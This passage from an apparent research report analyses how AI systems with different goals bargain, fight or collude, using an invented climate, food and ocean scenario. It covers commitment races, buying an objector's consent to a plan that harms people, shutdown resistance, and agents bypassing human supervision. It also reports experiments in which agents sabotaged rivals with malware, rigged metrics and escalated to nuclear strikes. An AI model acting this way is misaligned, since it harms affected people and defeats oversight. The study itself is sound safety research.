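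Other rules for dividing the land are just as reasonable. An equal split gives Climate 50 units, and a split according to the chances of winning gives it 60. If Climate insists on Nash's 62.5 and Food insists on the 40 units that match its chance of winning, their demands add up to 102.5 units, more than the 100 available. Two systems can therefore end up fighting even if each follows a defensible idea of fairness.

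### What readable programs could change

AI systems might escape some of these problems because software can, in principle, show others exactly how it will decide. In the one-round land game from the start of the report, both systems grab and get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each by sharing. If Climate commits to share no matter what Food does, Food still does best by grabbing. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no one-sided commitment leads to mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Climate's promise therefore has to depend on what Food does.

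*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows how a program can make such a promise. Suppose each principal submits a program that reads the other's program, shares if the two are identical, and grabs otherwise. Both programs then share. If Food's principal submits anything different, Climate's program grabs, and Food gets at most 1 point instead of 3. Neither principal gains by switching programs, so the systems cooperate even in a game they play only once.

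Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could get if the others tried to minimize its payoff. If a fight is the worst that Climate and Food can do to each other, this covers every deal between 50 and 75. Readable programs can therefore enforce a deal, but the systems still have to choose which one.

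Tennenholtz's program is also easy to break, because one extra space in Food's copy makes the two texts different. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call his equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run the other program to find out what it would do. These programs treat two others the same way if they behave alike, even if their texts differ. They need a way to avoid running each other forever, for instance by sharing without first running the other program in a small random fraction of cases.

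Software could also help with private information, and the ability to prove a fact is often enough to solve the problem. If Food can prove that its cost of fighting is only 5, it will do so, and Climate can take silence to mean that the cost is 35. But proving one fact sometimes reveals another that a rival can exploit. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country whose army may be strong or weak and whose defences have a weak point in one of two places. Inspectors assessing the army would also discover the weak point, which the rival could then attack. A strong country may therefore refuse inspection. Its rival may then take it for a weak one and offer too little, and the two go to war.

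In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each side uses a program that reveals that side's private information only to a program with matching commitments. A side that submits any other program learns nothing and is punished. They prove that this makes every efficient outcome possible in equilibrium, including some that are impossible when disclosure is unconditional. They present the result as an upper limit on what very transparent agents could achieve, and say that current systems lack the necessary abilities. They also mention a 2017 experiment in which an agent trained by trial and error to negotiate reached agreement with humans less often than a model that imitated people.

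### Safer ways to disagree

Agents that can read each other's code may still make incompatible demands. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) illustrates this with two AI assistants that schedule a meeting for their principals. Each principal gets 3 points for a meeting in its favourite slot, 1 point for one in the other's favourite, and nothing if the assistants pick different slots. A third slot gives both principals 1 point. If each principal expects the other's assistant to give way to one that never budges, both submit assistants that never budge, and the meeting doesn't happen.

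Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) proposed a way to limit the damage from such clashes in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the instructions principals give their representatives that leaves every principal at least as well off, however the representatives would otherwise have played. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two parties that would normally go to war over territory, but instead tell their delegates to accept a lottery with the same odds. Climate would then get 60 units instead of 50, and Food 40 instead of 25. Neither gives up any bargaining strength, because each has the same chance of winning the lottery as it had of winning the fight.

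An agent might still refuse, for fear that willingness to compromise would weaken its position. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore study programs that start with their normal demands, check whether these clash, and switch to a better outcome only if both programs name the same one. In the scheduling example, that could be the third slot. They prove that, if players are certain nobody will punish a program for being open to renegotiation, each player has reason to accept any such switch that gives it at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome.

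This guarantee can help Climate and Food. If only two splits of the land were workable, 55 to 45 and 70 to 30, the lowest efficient payoffs would be 55 for Climate and 30 for Food. The systems could fall back on those amounts, leaving 15 units unused, and each would still get 5 more units than from fighting. If they can divide the land freely, however, the guarantee adds nothing, because each side's worst efficient split is no better for it than fighting.

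### The race to commit

Binding commitments can also cause fights. If Climate proves that it has locked itself into demanding 74 units, Food does best to accept the remaining 26, since a fight is worth only 25 to it. Food could likewise commit to demanding 49, leaving Climate with 51. Whoever commits first takes almost the whole gain, so each has a reason to commit before it knows what the other has done. If both do, their demands add up to 123 and they fight. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who studies the future of AI, called this the "commitment races" problem in 2019.

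Systems that can read each other's code have more reason to race to commit first. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, from the London-based Center on Long-Term Risk, acknowledges that transparency may make aggressive commitments more credible as well as cooperative ones. *Boomerang*, a proposal that responds to Kokotajlo's argument, would impose a delay before any commitment becomes binding. When the delay ends, each participant confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can base this choice on the others' earlier decisions. Climate and Food would then see that their commitments clash while they could still back down. But a system that found a way around the delay could commit first, so the protocol needs some way to ensure that every system follows it.

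Today's systems also probably couldn't prove their commitments. The programs in these theorems are a few lines long, whereas a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can reliably predict from those numbers how the model would act in a dispute. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* warns that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical. Climate might confirm which model Food runs on, but Food's choices would also depend on its instructions, data and tools, and its principal could later replace the model. Climate could test a copy of Food's model, but the copy might behave differently in the test than Food would in actual use.

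Other systems can check some promises without this kind of inspection, by watching what happens. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study safe Pareto improvements that rest on such promises. One type is disarmament, in which a player promises not to take certain actions. If Climate promises not to cut off Food's fertiliser, Food can tell when the promise is broken even if it doesn't understand Climate's model. The promise holds only if Climate expects to lose more from the response to a breach than it gains from the breach.

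### Growing power and missing limits

In a 2020 research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Jesse Clifton argued that failed bargains between very powerful AI systems could be catastrophic, and that greater capability would not automatically prevent them. Fearon's model supports the second point, since the sides in it fight without making any mistake in their reasoning. But neither Fearon's cases nor the theorems about programs involve AI systems with global mandates, and language models may not weigh expected gains as Fearon's model assumes when they negotiate.

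In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a different conflict, between humanity and AI systems of roughly equal power. He expects both sides to struggle to estimate their chances, because test scores don't translate into odds of victory and there is no earlier war of this kind to learn from. He also expects power to shift quickly, because AI capabilities may rise in sudden jumps and AI systems may increasingly improve themselves. Sudden shifts are especially dangerous because they leave little time to adjust the terms of a deal.

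These arguments apply only partly to Climate and Food. If Climate received a more capable model months before Food did, its chance of winning could jump, as in the four-year example. If both ran on the same model, upgrades would reach them together and the odds might barely change. They would also tend to interpret shared data similarly, which would remove one source of disagreement.

Goldstein recommends making AI systems reason more like humans for a similar reason. But he also suggests giving them very different designs, so that they find it hard to combine against people. This variety could make conflict between the systems more likely by making it harder for them to agree on the odds.

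Goldstein's remaining concern is how far a war would go once it started. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and its opponent gets 0.3. Each side therefore does best to hold back if it expects the other to do so, and to fight without limits if it expects the other to fight that way.

Following the economist Thomas Schelling, Goldstein argues that such expectations rest on focal points, which are limits so obvious that both sides recognise them without discussion. Examples can include a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Many of these limits depend on symmetry. An army may spare enemy cities because it has cities of its own to protect, but AI systems may have no cities or civilians.

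Climate and Food would have more in common with each other than with a human army. Both would depend on data centres, power lines and bank accounts, and each could leave the other's alone, expecting the same in return. This would not protect the villages on the disputed plain, which neither system's measure covers.

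## Theory: how systems with different goals may agree on a harmful plan

If Climate, Food and Ocean settle their disputes, they avoid the waste of a fight, but the settlement may still be bad for people. All three systems would have to approve it, and their goals are very different, but this protects people only if harm to people gives at least one system a reason to object. None of the three measures provides such a reason.

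### Three votes for the worse plan

Suppose the systems must choose between two plans for a long stretch of coast. Each plan has four scores from 0 to 10, for climate, food, ocean and human welfare. Human welfare covers the homes, incomes and rights that the systems' measures leave out. The scores in this section are invented.

| | Climate | Food | Ocean | Human welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
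| **Plan B** | 8 | 7 | 8 | 1 |

All three systems prefer plan B. Their bargain might give the three goals unequal weights, perhaps because Climate has the most money, but no choice of weights makes plan A win. Switching from A to B raises the weighted total by 3 times Climate's weight plus 2 times Food's plus 3 times Ocean's, so B scores higher unless every weight is zero. Nash's bargaining rule also selects B, as does any other rule that selects the plan all the systems prefer.

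Plan A can win only if human welfare counts too. If the three goals have a weight of 1 each and human welfare has a weight of *w*, plan A scores 15 + 6*w* and plan B scores 23 + *w*, so plan A wins only when *w* is more than 1.6. If human welfare also has a weight of 1, plan B still wins by 24 to 21. Adding a fourth system that represented people and had the same weight as the others would therefore not change the result. The right value of *w* can't be measured, because it depends on how much carbon, food and fish people should give up to keep their homes.

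In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave a theoretical basis for weighted sums like these. He assumed that each member of a group chooses between gambles by maximising an expected score, that the group does the same, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. He proved that such a group must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' scores. If the group must also follow any unanimous preference, it can give no member a negative weight.

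Harsanyi was thinking of a society of people, where the sum would include everyone affected. When the members are Climate, Food and Ocean, the sum has three terms, none of which is human welfare, so the systems could meet Harsanyi's conditions and still choose plan B.

The systems would also ignore ways to protect people that would only slightly set back their own goals. Suppose a third plan scores 7.9, 6.9 and 7.9 on the systems' goals and 5 on human welfare. Compared with plan B, each system loses only 0.1 points and people gain 4. The systems would still choose B unless people noticed the third plan and had something to offer in exchange for it.

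### Buying the objector's consent

All three AIs agreed on plan B because it raised all three of their scores. Suppose instead that plan B scores 9 for climate, 4 for food, 9 for ocean and 1 for human welfare. The food AI now objects because plan A scores 5 for food. Its objection helps people, although it objects only because plan B would feed fewer of them.

Climate and Ocean gain 4 points each from plan B, while Food loses only 1. These two can offer Food a side payment, such as irrigation and fertiliser for its land elsewhere. If each gives up 1 point's worth of money and Food gains 2 points from it, the final scores are 8, 6 and 8. All three systems now prefer plan B to plan A, and human welfare is still 1.

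Each system only has to prefer the whole deal by its own measure, so the compensation to Food can be very inefficient. Climate and Ocean could give up almost 8 points between them and still gain overall, and they need to raise Food's score by only a little more than 1. The deal therefore works as long as more than an eighth of what they give up reaches Food.

Differing goals protect people only while such payments fail. They might fail because Food's principal forbids it to accept money from other systems, or because Food exaggerates its loss and asks for too much. Food may also doubt that the money will keep coming once the plan is under way. The same obstacles can lead systems to fight, so their designers face a dilemma. Programs that can prove facts and keep promises would help Climate and Food share a plain peacefully, but would also help Climate and Ocean buy Food's consent to plan B.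 And if Climate and Ocean can carry out the plan without Food, they don't need to pay.

Giving the systems some concern for people may be a weak safeguard for the same reason. Under the original plan B, with scores of 8, 7, 8 and 1, people lose 5 points. If each system counts a point of human welfare as half a point of its own goal, it subtracts 2.5 from its gain. Climate and Ocean are still 0.5 ahead, while Food is 0.5 behind and objects. Climate and Ocean can offer Food 1 point between them, which is enough to win it over if little is wasted. Their combined gain is large enough to make up Food's loss until each system counts a point of human welfare as more than about 0.53 points of its own goal.

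If Food has a fixed limit and refuses any plan that scores below 4 on human welfare, Climate and Ocean can't change its decision by offering it something in return. The limit blocks such plans only if Food can measure human welfare reliably and the other two can't proceed without it.

### Different goals, similar means

Systems with different goals may also seek some of the same means to achieve them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any capable AI system would have reasons to protect itself and acquire resources, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012. Philosophers call it instrumental convergence, because different final goals lead to the same instruments, or means. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives the example of a robot that can't fetch coffee if it has been destroyed. Climate, Food and Ocean can all use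 more money, electricity and computing power, and none can pursue its goal once switched off. *Institutional AI* includes self-improvement and the preservation of current goals among these means.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his aims, but he doesn't try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, an AI system whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stockpile resources first, since that would delay the milk.

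Gallow then asks what we could predict about a very intelligent agent if we knew nothing about its desires. He assumes that a random draw gives every possible outcome a score for how much the agent desires it, without favouring any outcome in advance. For any two actions, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either. But he finds three biases when the agent has more than two options or makes several choices in a row.

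The agent somewhat favours actions with predictable results. An action that might lead to many outcomes has an expected score close to the average, because good and bad outcomes partly cancel out. An action with one certain outcome has that outcome's full score, so it is more likely to be the best option or the worst. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the spread of an action's expected score is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. That square root is 1 for a certain outcome, about 0.71 for an even chance of two outcomes, and 0.5 for an even chance of four.

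The agent also favours choices that keep more options open. Suppose someone offers it ten different prizes, one a day, and the offers end when it takes one. It takes the first prize only if it prefers it to the other nine, so there is a 90 percent chance that it waits. Finally, it tends to keep its current desires, because a future self with different desires might choose something it would not choose now.

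None of these biases is a drive for survival or resources. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, which gives it another choice each time it survives. A preference for more choices favours roulette. He concludes that Bostrom's thesis contains some truth but is "mostly false", and that it doesn't establish that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligent system.

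The objection is strong against the claim that almost any possible goal leads an agent to seek power, but much weaker for Climate, Food and Ocean, because their goals are not random. Gallow assumes random desires only for the sake of argument, and admits that a system trained for a task might well end up wanting to do that task. An agent that tries to maximise tonnes of carbon, with no upper limit, can nearly always use more money. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) supports Gallow's view that such arguments need substantive assumptions about the agents, and the stated goals of these three systems supply some of those assumptions.

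Gallow's point about trade-offs still applies to them. Climate would not spend a year taking over a power company if planting trees during that year stored more carbon. A system with a limited task, such as planting trees on one plain and then stopping, would have less use for extra resources.

Avoiding shutdown is a less certain shared aim. If the climate fund shut Climate down to install a better system with the same goal, carbon storage would rise, so Climate's goal would give it no reason to resist. Climate would have a reason to resist if the new system had a different goal, though even this is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationally pursuing a goal doesn't require an agent to keep that goal.

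Shared means can lead to conflict as well as collusion. If Climate spends a million dollars, Food can't spend the same million, so a common need for money makes them rivals. But a law that made all AI systems harder to shut down could serve all three at once, though each would still prefer to let the others pay for the lobbying. Climate might also benefit if Food were shut down, since that would free the river plain for trees. Instrumental convergence therefore gives the systems a common interest mainly in protections that they can't get separately.

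### How repetition holds a deal together

A system that agreed to share the cost of lobbying could still break its promise. But if the systems deal with each other repeatedly, they can punish cheating in later rounds, and this can sustain collusion even without a contract or any communication.

Let *δ* be the weight an agent gives to a payoff in the next round, compared with the same payoff now. If *δ* is 0.9, then 10 points next round are worth 9 points today. An agent that cooperates gets *C* in every round. If it cheats, it gets a larger payoff *D* once and a smaller payoff *P* in every later round, as the others punish it. Cooperating forever is worth *C*/(1 − *δ*), and cheating is worth *D* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperation is at least as good when

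*δ* ≥ (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *P*).

In the land game from the start of the report, *C* is 3, *D* is 5 and *P* is 1. The condition gives (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, so sharing can last if both agents value the next round at least half as much as the current one.

Suppose that *n* equal sellers in a price cartel earn a total profit of 100 per round by keeping prices high, so each gets 100/*n*. A seller that slightly undercuts the others takes nearly the whole 100 for one round, and then a price war reduces everyone's profit to zero. The required weight is (100 − 100/*n*)/100, or 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.9 for ten. Larger cartels are harder to sustain because each member has a smaller share and gains more by cheating.

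The calculation assumes that everyone notices the cheating after one round. If cheating stays hidden for *L* rounds, the cheat collects the higher payoff for longer, and *δ* raised to the power *L* must reach the same threshold. With yearly rounds and a weight of 0.9, two sellers could sustain their cartel even if cheating took about six and a half years to discover, but ten sellers would have to discover it within one year. Climate, Food and Ocean are only three systems, which helps them collude, but some of their promises would be hard to check. Ocean could see fishing boats on satellite images within days, but a false report about soil carbon might go unnoticed for years.

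The original plan B needs no punishment. If each system's part in the plan raises its own measure, a system gains less by cheating than by cooperating. *D* is then smaller than *C* and the required weight falls below zero, so even a system that places no weight on the future would keep to the plan.

Repetition matters more when Food has to be paid. Climate gets 8 each year while it pays. If it stops, it gets 9 for one year and then 5 each year, because Food insists on plan A. Climate keeps paying if its weight on the future is at least (9 − 8)/(9 − 5) = 0.25, a low threshold. This works only if Food can return to plan A. If the plan empties the coastal villages in its first year and nobody can restore them, Food can no longer punish Climate for stopping payment and would have to demand the money in advance.

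The weight an agent gives the future also depends on whether it expects to still be running. If the climate fund has a 20 percent chance each year of replacing Climate with a system that ignores old arrangements, Climate's weight can't exceed 0.8. Announcing an end date for all the systems has a stronger effect. In the land game, nobody can punish grabbing in the last round, so both agents grab then. That removes the reason to share in the round before, and so on back to the first. Both measures would undermine cooperation that people want just as much.

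If the condition is met, collusion can last once it exists. But it is also an equilibrium for both agents to grab in every round, and we can't tell from the formula which pattern a group of agents will settle into.

### Drexler's case that collusion would be hard

Some researchers expect highly capable AI systems to find a way to cooperate against people whenever all the systems would gain from it. They point out that the systems don't need similar goals, only goals that aren't exactly opposed. The engineer K. Eric Drexler disputes that collusion is inevitable, and argues that whether AI systems can collude depends largely on how people arrange them.

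In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) imagined using several very capable systems to answer questions, including questions about AI safety, without trusting any one of them. Some would propose answers, and others would look for errors and deception. His 2025 restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder. Climate, Food and Ocean meet few of the conditions that make it harder.

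| | Makes collusion harder | Climate, Food and Ocean |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of systems** | Many | Three |
| **Effect of one refusal** | The scheme fails | Depends on whether the others can proceed alone |
| **Backgrounds and goals** | Diverse, sometimes opposed | Different goals, possibly the same model |
| **Communication** | A few controlled channels | Open negotiation |
| **Decisions** | One at a time, hard for others to observe | Repeated for years, often visible |
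| **Knowledge of the situation** | Little in common | A great deal in common |

A diverse group of reviewing systems is more likely to expose a harmful plan. Suppose ten systems review a plan, and each has a 20 percent chance of exposing it. If their results are independent, the chance that all ten miss it or stay silent is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent, so the chance that at least one exposes it is about 89 percent. If all ten have exactly the same blind spots, they succeed or fail together, and the chance is only 20 percent.

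Drexler argues that the helpful conditions are practical because developers have other reasons to want them. Competing proposals and varied critics improve answers, and a system that solves one problem at a time, with no memory of earlier ones, gives more consistent results. This argument is plausible for a panel that answers questions, but it fits Climate poorly because Climate has to monitor forests for decades, remember its contracts and negotiate with others.

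Systems with different jobs may also be less diverse than they look. Many AI products run on the same few models, so ten reviewers from ten companies might share much of their training. Anderson (2026) warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that when one copy of a model starts to misbehave in a particular situation, other copies are likely to do the same. The behaviour can spread through messages between agents, or many agents can react to the same thing in their surroundings, such as a popular website or a shared code repository. He concludes that monitoring systems should run on different models from the agents they monitor, preferably from different model families.

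Training can also make agents more willing to follow each other. Developers now train some models to work as subagents, which carry out parts of a task for a coordinating agent. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that this training helped make its agents defer to other agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. He says the training may also encourage agents to communicate in compressed ways that people find harder to read, which would weaken controls on communication. Competitive training might reduce deference, but he expects it to bring conflict and exploitation instead.

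These replies weaken Drexler's argument without refuting it. He claims that careful designers can make collusion difficult, and the effects of shared training mainly show that designers must do more than give systems different names, instructions and goals. Shared training could also prevent harm. If it gave all three systems the same firm objection to emptying villages, they would all reject plan B. But when three principals each launch their own system, nobody is in charge of the overall arrangement, so Drexler's ideas would be more useful to a regulator setting up varied, independent systems to examine what Climate, Food and Ocean propose.

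### When agents that accept correction stop waiting for it

Human supervision may not prevent a harmful plan, even though the principals could reject it if each system asked for approval before acting. An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction, including being switched off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that individually corrigible agents can become incorrigible as a group.

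The analysis starts from a 2017 model with one agent and one human. The agent can act at once, wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off. The action is worth *u* to both, but only the human knows *u*. Switching off is worth 0. If the human never makes mistakes, waiting is at least as good as acting, because the human allows good actions and blocks bad ones. For example, if *u* is equally likely to be 3 or −2, acting is worth 0.5 on average, while waiting is worth 1.5.

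Waiting is less valuable when the human makes mistakes. In the model, the human approves an action worth *u* with probability *e*^(*u*/*β*)/(*e*^(*u*/*β*) + 1), where a larger *β* means more mistakes. With *β* = 1, the human approves an action worth 1 about 73 percent of the time and an action worth −1 about 27 percent of the time. Suppose the agent's estimate of *u* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the agent waits exactly when *μ* lies between −*σ*²/(2*β*) and *σ*²/(2*β*). With *σ* and *β* both 1, these limits are −0.5 and 0.5. When *μ* is outside the limits, the agent is confident enough in its own judgement that it prefers not to risk a human error.

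The main example adds a second agent. Each agent controls an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager supervises both. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40 percent of the budget and the second gets 60 percent, so the total value is 0.4*u*<sub>1</sub> + 0.6*u*<sub>2</sub>. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. Each agent is individually corrigible, because if the other has switched off, it expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching. The table shows what each agent expects when both are active.

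| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | Agent 1: −0.10, Agent 2: 0.10 | Agent 1: 0.41, Agent 2: 0.03 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | Agent 1: −0.18, Agent 2: 0.39 | Agent 1: 0.39, Agent 2: 0.40 |

Agent 1 does better by launching, whatever Agent 2 does. Agent 2 would wait if it expected Agent 1 to wait, but it expects Agent 1 to launch, so it launches too. In the only equilibrium, therefore, both bypass the manager, although each expects to do far better if both wait. Launching first removes the manager's option to run only the other agent's campaign, which the launching agent expects to lose money.

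The agents have the same goal, since both receive the same actual payoff, and they differ only in their beliefs about which campaign is better. They never agree to escape control, so in the terms of this report, this is miscoordination rather than collusion. Supervision can therefore fail without a plot for an auditor to discover.

The proof depends on how much one agent's action adds when the other agent also acts. If the value of both actions together is *u*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub>, the other agent's contribution adds the same amount to each of the first agent's options. It doesn't change which option is best, so an agent that would wait if it were alone still waits. Agrawal and colleagues prove that in this additive case individual corrigibility is necessary and sufficient for group corrigibility.

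When the values aren't additive, the agent has to apply the test for waiting to the value its action adds instead of to *u*. In the advertising example, Agent 1's launch adds 0.4*u*<sub>1</sub> − 0.4*u*<sub>2</sub> when Agent 2 is already launching. This has mean 0.384 and variance 0.32, so the upper limit for waiting is 0.32/2 = 0.16. The mean is well above the limit, so Agent 1 launches.

Small interactions can have the same effect. For example, an action worth 0.4 on average might become worth 0.55 when the other agent also acts, perhaps because two building projects can share a road. With *σ* and *β* equal to 1, the agent would wait at 0.4 but not at 0.55. The values of Climate's and Food's projects would rarely be additive, because the systems use the same land, water and money.

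An earlier version of the paper includes an example closer to the case of two systems with separate principals. Two countries each have an AI system that responds to cyberattacks. Agrawal and colleagues assign each system 6 points if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act alone. If only one waits, it gets 2 and the other gets 4. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, so each system's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Communication between the systems could improve the outcome, but they might also use it to arrange plan B.

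The theorems cover a much simpler situation than three worldwide systems. They concern two agents, one human and a shared payoff, and the agents choose at the same time without communicating or learning. Agrawal and colleagues expect greater difficulties with several principals but leave that case to future work. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, had earlier studied two agents that can always ask a human for supervision, but their results cover only simpler special cases. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* finds that even in a related model with a single agent, small changes, such as making human feedback reduce the payoff, can be enough to stop the agent from accepting correction.

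The off-switch model also assumes that an agent can act without permission. If the marketing manager controlled the only account that could pay for the advertisements, neither agent could launch first, whatever it expected the other to do. A principal could control Climate's bank account in the same way, but that would be harder with a system that has to make thousands of payments a day.

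## Experiments: agents given incompatible goals

Bargaining theory describes agents that calculate what they stand to gain from a fight or a deal. Language models learned from human writing, so they may react quite differently to conflicting instructions. The most direct test so far appears in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a post from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

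### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's researchers ran three copies of one model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth machine held a program written in the programming language Python. One copy was told to rewrite it in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. At first, none knew the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and the researchers did 120 runs with each model.

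The program could end up in only one language, so at most one agent could succeed. Each agent was only following its own instructions, but when their work conflicted, the agents quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. This happened with every model Anthropic tested. The rivals Fearon describes fight because they hide their strength from each other, whereas these agents did not even know what the others wanted.

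The agents then sabotaged each other with increasing force. They shut down their rivals' programs and automated the shutdowns to repeat. They also disabled accounts and disguised their own programs as a rival's or as routine maintenance tools. Anthropic describes some of the code as self-replicating malware. One copy of Mythos Preview considered cutting off the other two agents' access. It noted that this might harm real colleagues, but weighed that against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable.

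Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, and by passivity if all but one gave up. It ended in a truce if all three agreed to a settlement. The remaining runs ended without a resolution.

Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the test, ended by force or never settled. Anthropic attributes this to the models repeatedly failing to consider what the other agents were trying to do. Mythos 5 ended 98 percent of its runs in a truce. In many of the successful runs, the agents apologised and explained the conflict in notes left with the code, removed their harmful programs, and asked a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had shown integrity and that it had behaved badly.

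The 98 percent figure describes how the runs ended, and some of them included serious sabotage before that. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then later restored their access and agreed to a truce. This did little lasting damage to a test program, but if Climate cut the power to Food's cold stores and restored it two days later, the food would already have spoiled.

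Hammond and colleagues did not expect conflict to fade as AI systems improve. Mythos 5's record is some evidence that conflict can fade, at least between copies of one model. Anthropic is more cautious, because models better at carrying out tasks can also use force sooner.

### A contest in place of a fight

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a tournament in which they agreed to compare the program's performance in each language and keep the winner. The agent working in Rust expected Rust to win, and called its proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for performance measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust, and at one point in its reasoning it warned against appearing to pick metrics that suited it. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

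A contest can serve the same purpose as the lotteries Fearon suggests for prizes that can't be divided. Suppose, using invented numbers, that if sabotage continues, each agent has a 20 percent chance of finishing its task and there is a 40 percent chance that none of them does. A random draw gives each agent a 33 percent chance, so all three should prefer it. But if Rust has a 90 percent chance of winning a speed test and the other two have only 5 percent each, those two should refuse the test and propose a draw. If either of them accepts the test, it has misjudged its odds or cares about something besides its own assignment.

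The losers also kept their word, which we would not expect from Powell's argument unless something bound them to the result. These agents may not have pursued their goals as single-mindedly as the theory assumes. That would make a fight less likely, but also make them less reliable representatives of their users.

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, a commentary on Anthropic's post, argues that the truce succeeded but the delegation failed. A truce is not collusion if the agents stop fighting, explain the problem and call a human, because that returns the decision to the people concerned. But the tournament counts as collusion because the agents themselves chose which user would get the program, and two users lost what they had asked for under an agreement they had no part in.

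This is a mild case, because two of the three users had to be disappointed whatever happened, and a contest does less damage than sabotage. But the losing users had no chance to object to the test. A company might want its program in Go because its staff know only Go, and a speed test doesn't measure that.

Climate and Food could settle their dispute over the river plain in the same way. They might agree to give it to whichever project earns more per hectare, a rule Climate proposes because it knows the price of stored carbon is about to rise. Food loses and withdraws. The food agency had wanted that plain because the nearby towns had no other food supply, but the rule was based only on earnings.

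The commentary recommends rules that agents can't renegotiate among themselves, such as having someone outside the group judge whether a task is complete. It also recommends denying agents administrator rights, which they needed to lock each other out. In the test, the researchers gave the agents both those rights and the conflicting tasks. Anthropic says that behaviour in real deployments inspired the design, but the 98 percent figure doesn't measure how often such conflicts arise in practice or how they end. All the agents were Claude models, and Anthropic published the results as a blog post without a formal paper or code.

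### From eight nations to two nuclear rivals

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already tested five language models, now long out of date, in simulated international crises. In each run, copies of one model controlled eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Some nations had instructions to change the world order, and others to preserve it. Each day a nation could send messages and take up to three of 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers ran each model ten times from each of three starting points: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack.

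Each action received a score for its severity. A conciliatory action scored −2, a non-violent escalation 12, a violent one 28 and a nuclear one 60, so one nuclear strike outweighed 29 conciliatory actions. Starting from a calm world, GPT-3.5's average daily score per nation rose from about 10 to 26. No model's score showed a statistically significant decline from any starting point, and all the models built up their nations' armies.

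GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in at most about 0.2 percent of their actions. A version of GPT-4 that was not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm used them in about 7 percent, which suggests that such training matters a great deal. Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they did not sufficiently study nations without conflicting goals, so the results don't show whether the models tend to escalate in general or were responding to those goals.

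*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

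Players used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games and threatened a strategic attack on the rival's homeland in 76 percent. King's College London's announcement, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, describes the 95 percent as threats, but Payne's paper counts actual use. Full strategic war broke out in three games. In two of them, a rule that randomly made some actions more severe than the player intended caused the last step. The critical forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* takes its title from those two games.

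Threats mostly failed, with opponents de-escalating after only 25 percent of nuclear threats or strikes. The players sometimes reduced the level of violence, but they never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time. At higher levels, it usually did something more severe than it had announced, and Fearon expects this kind of misrepresentation between rivals.

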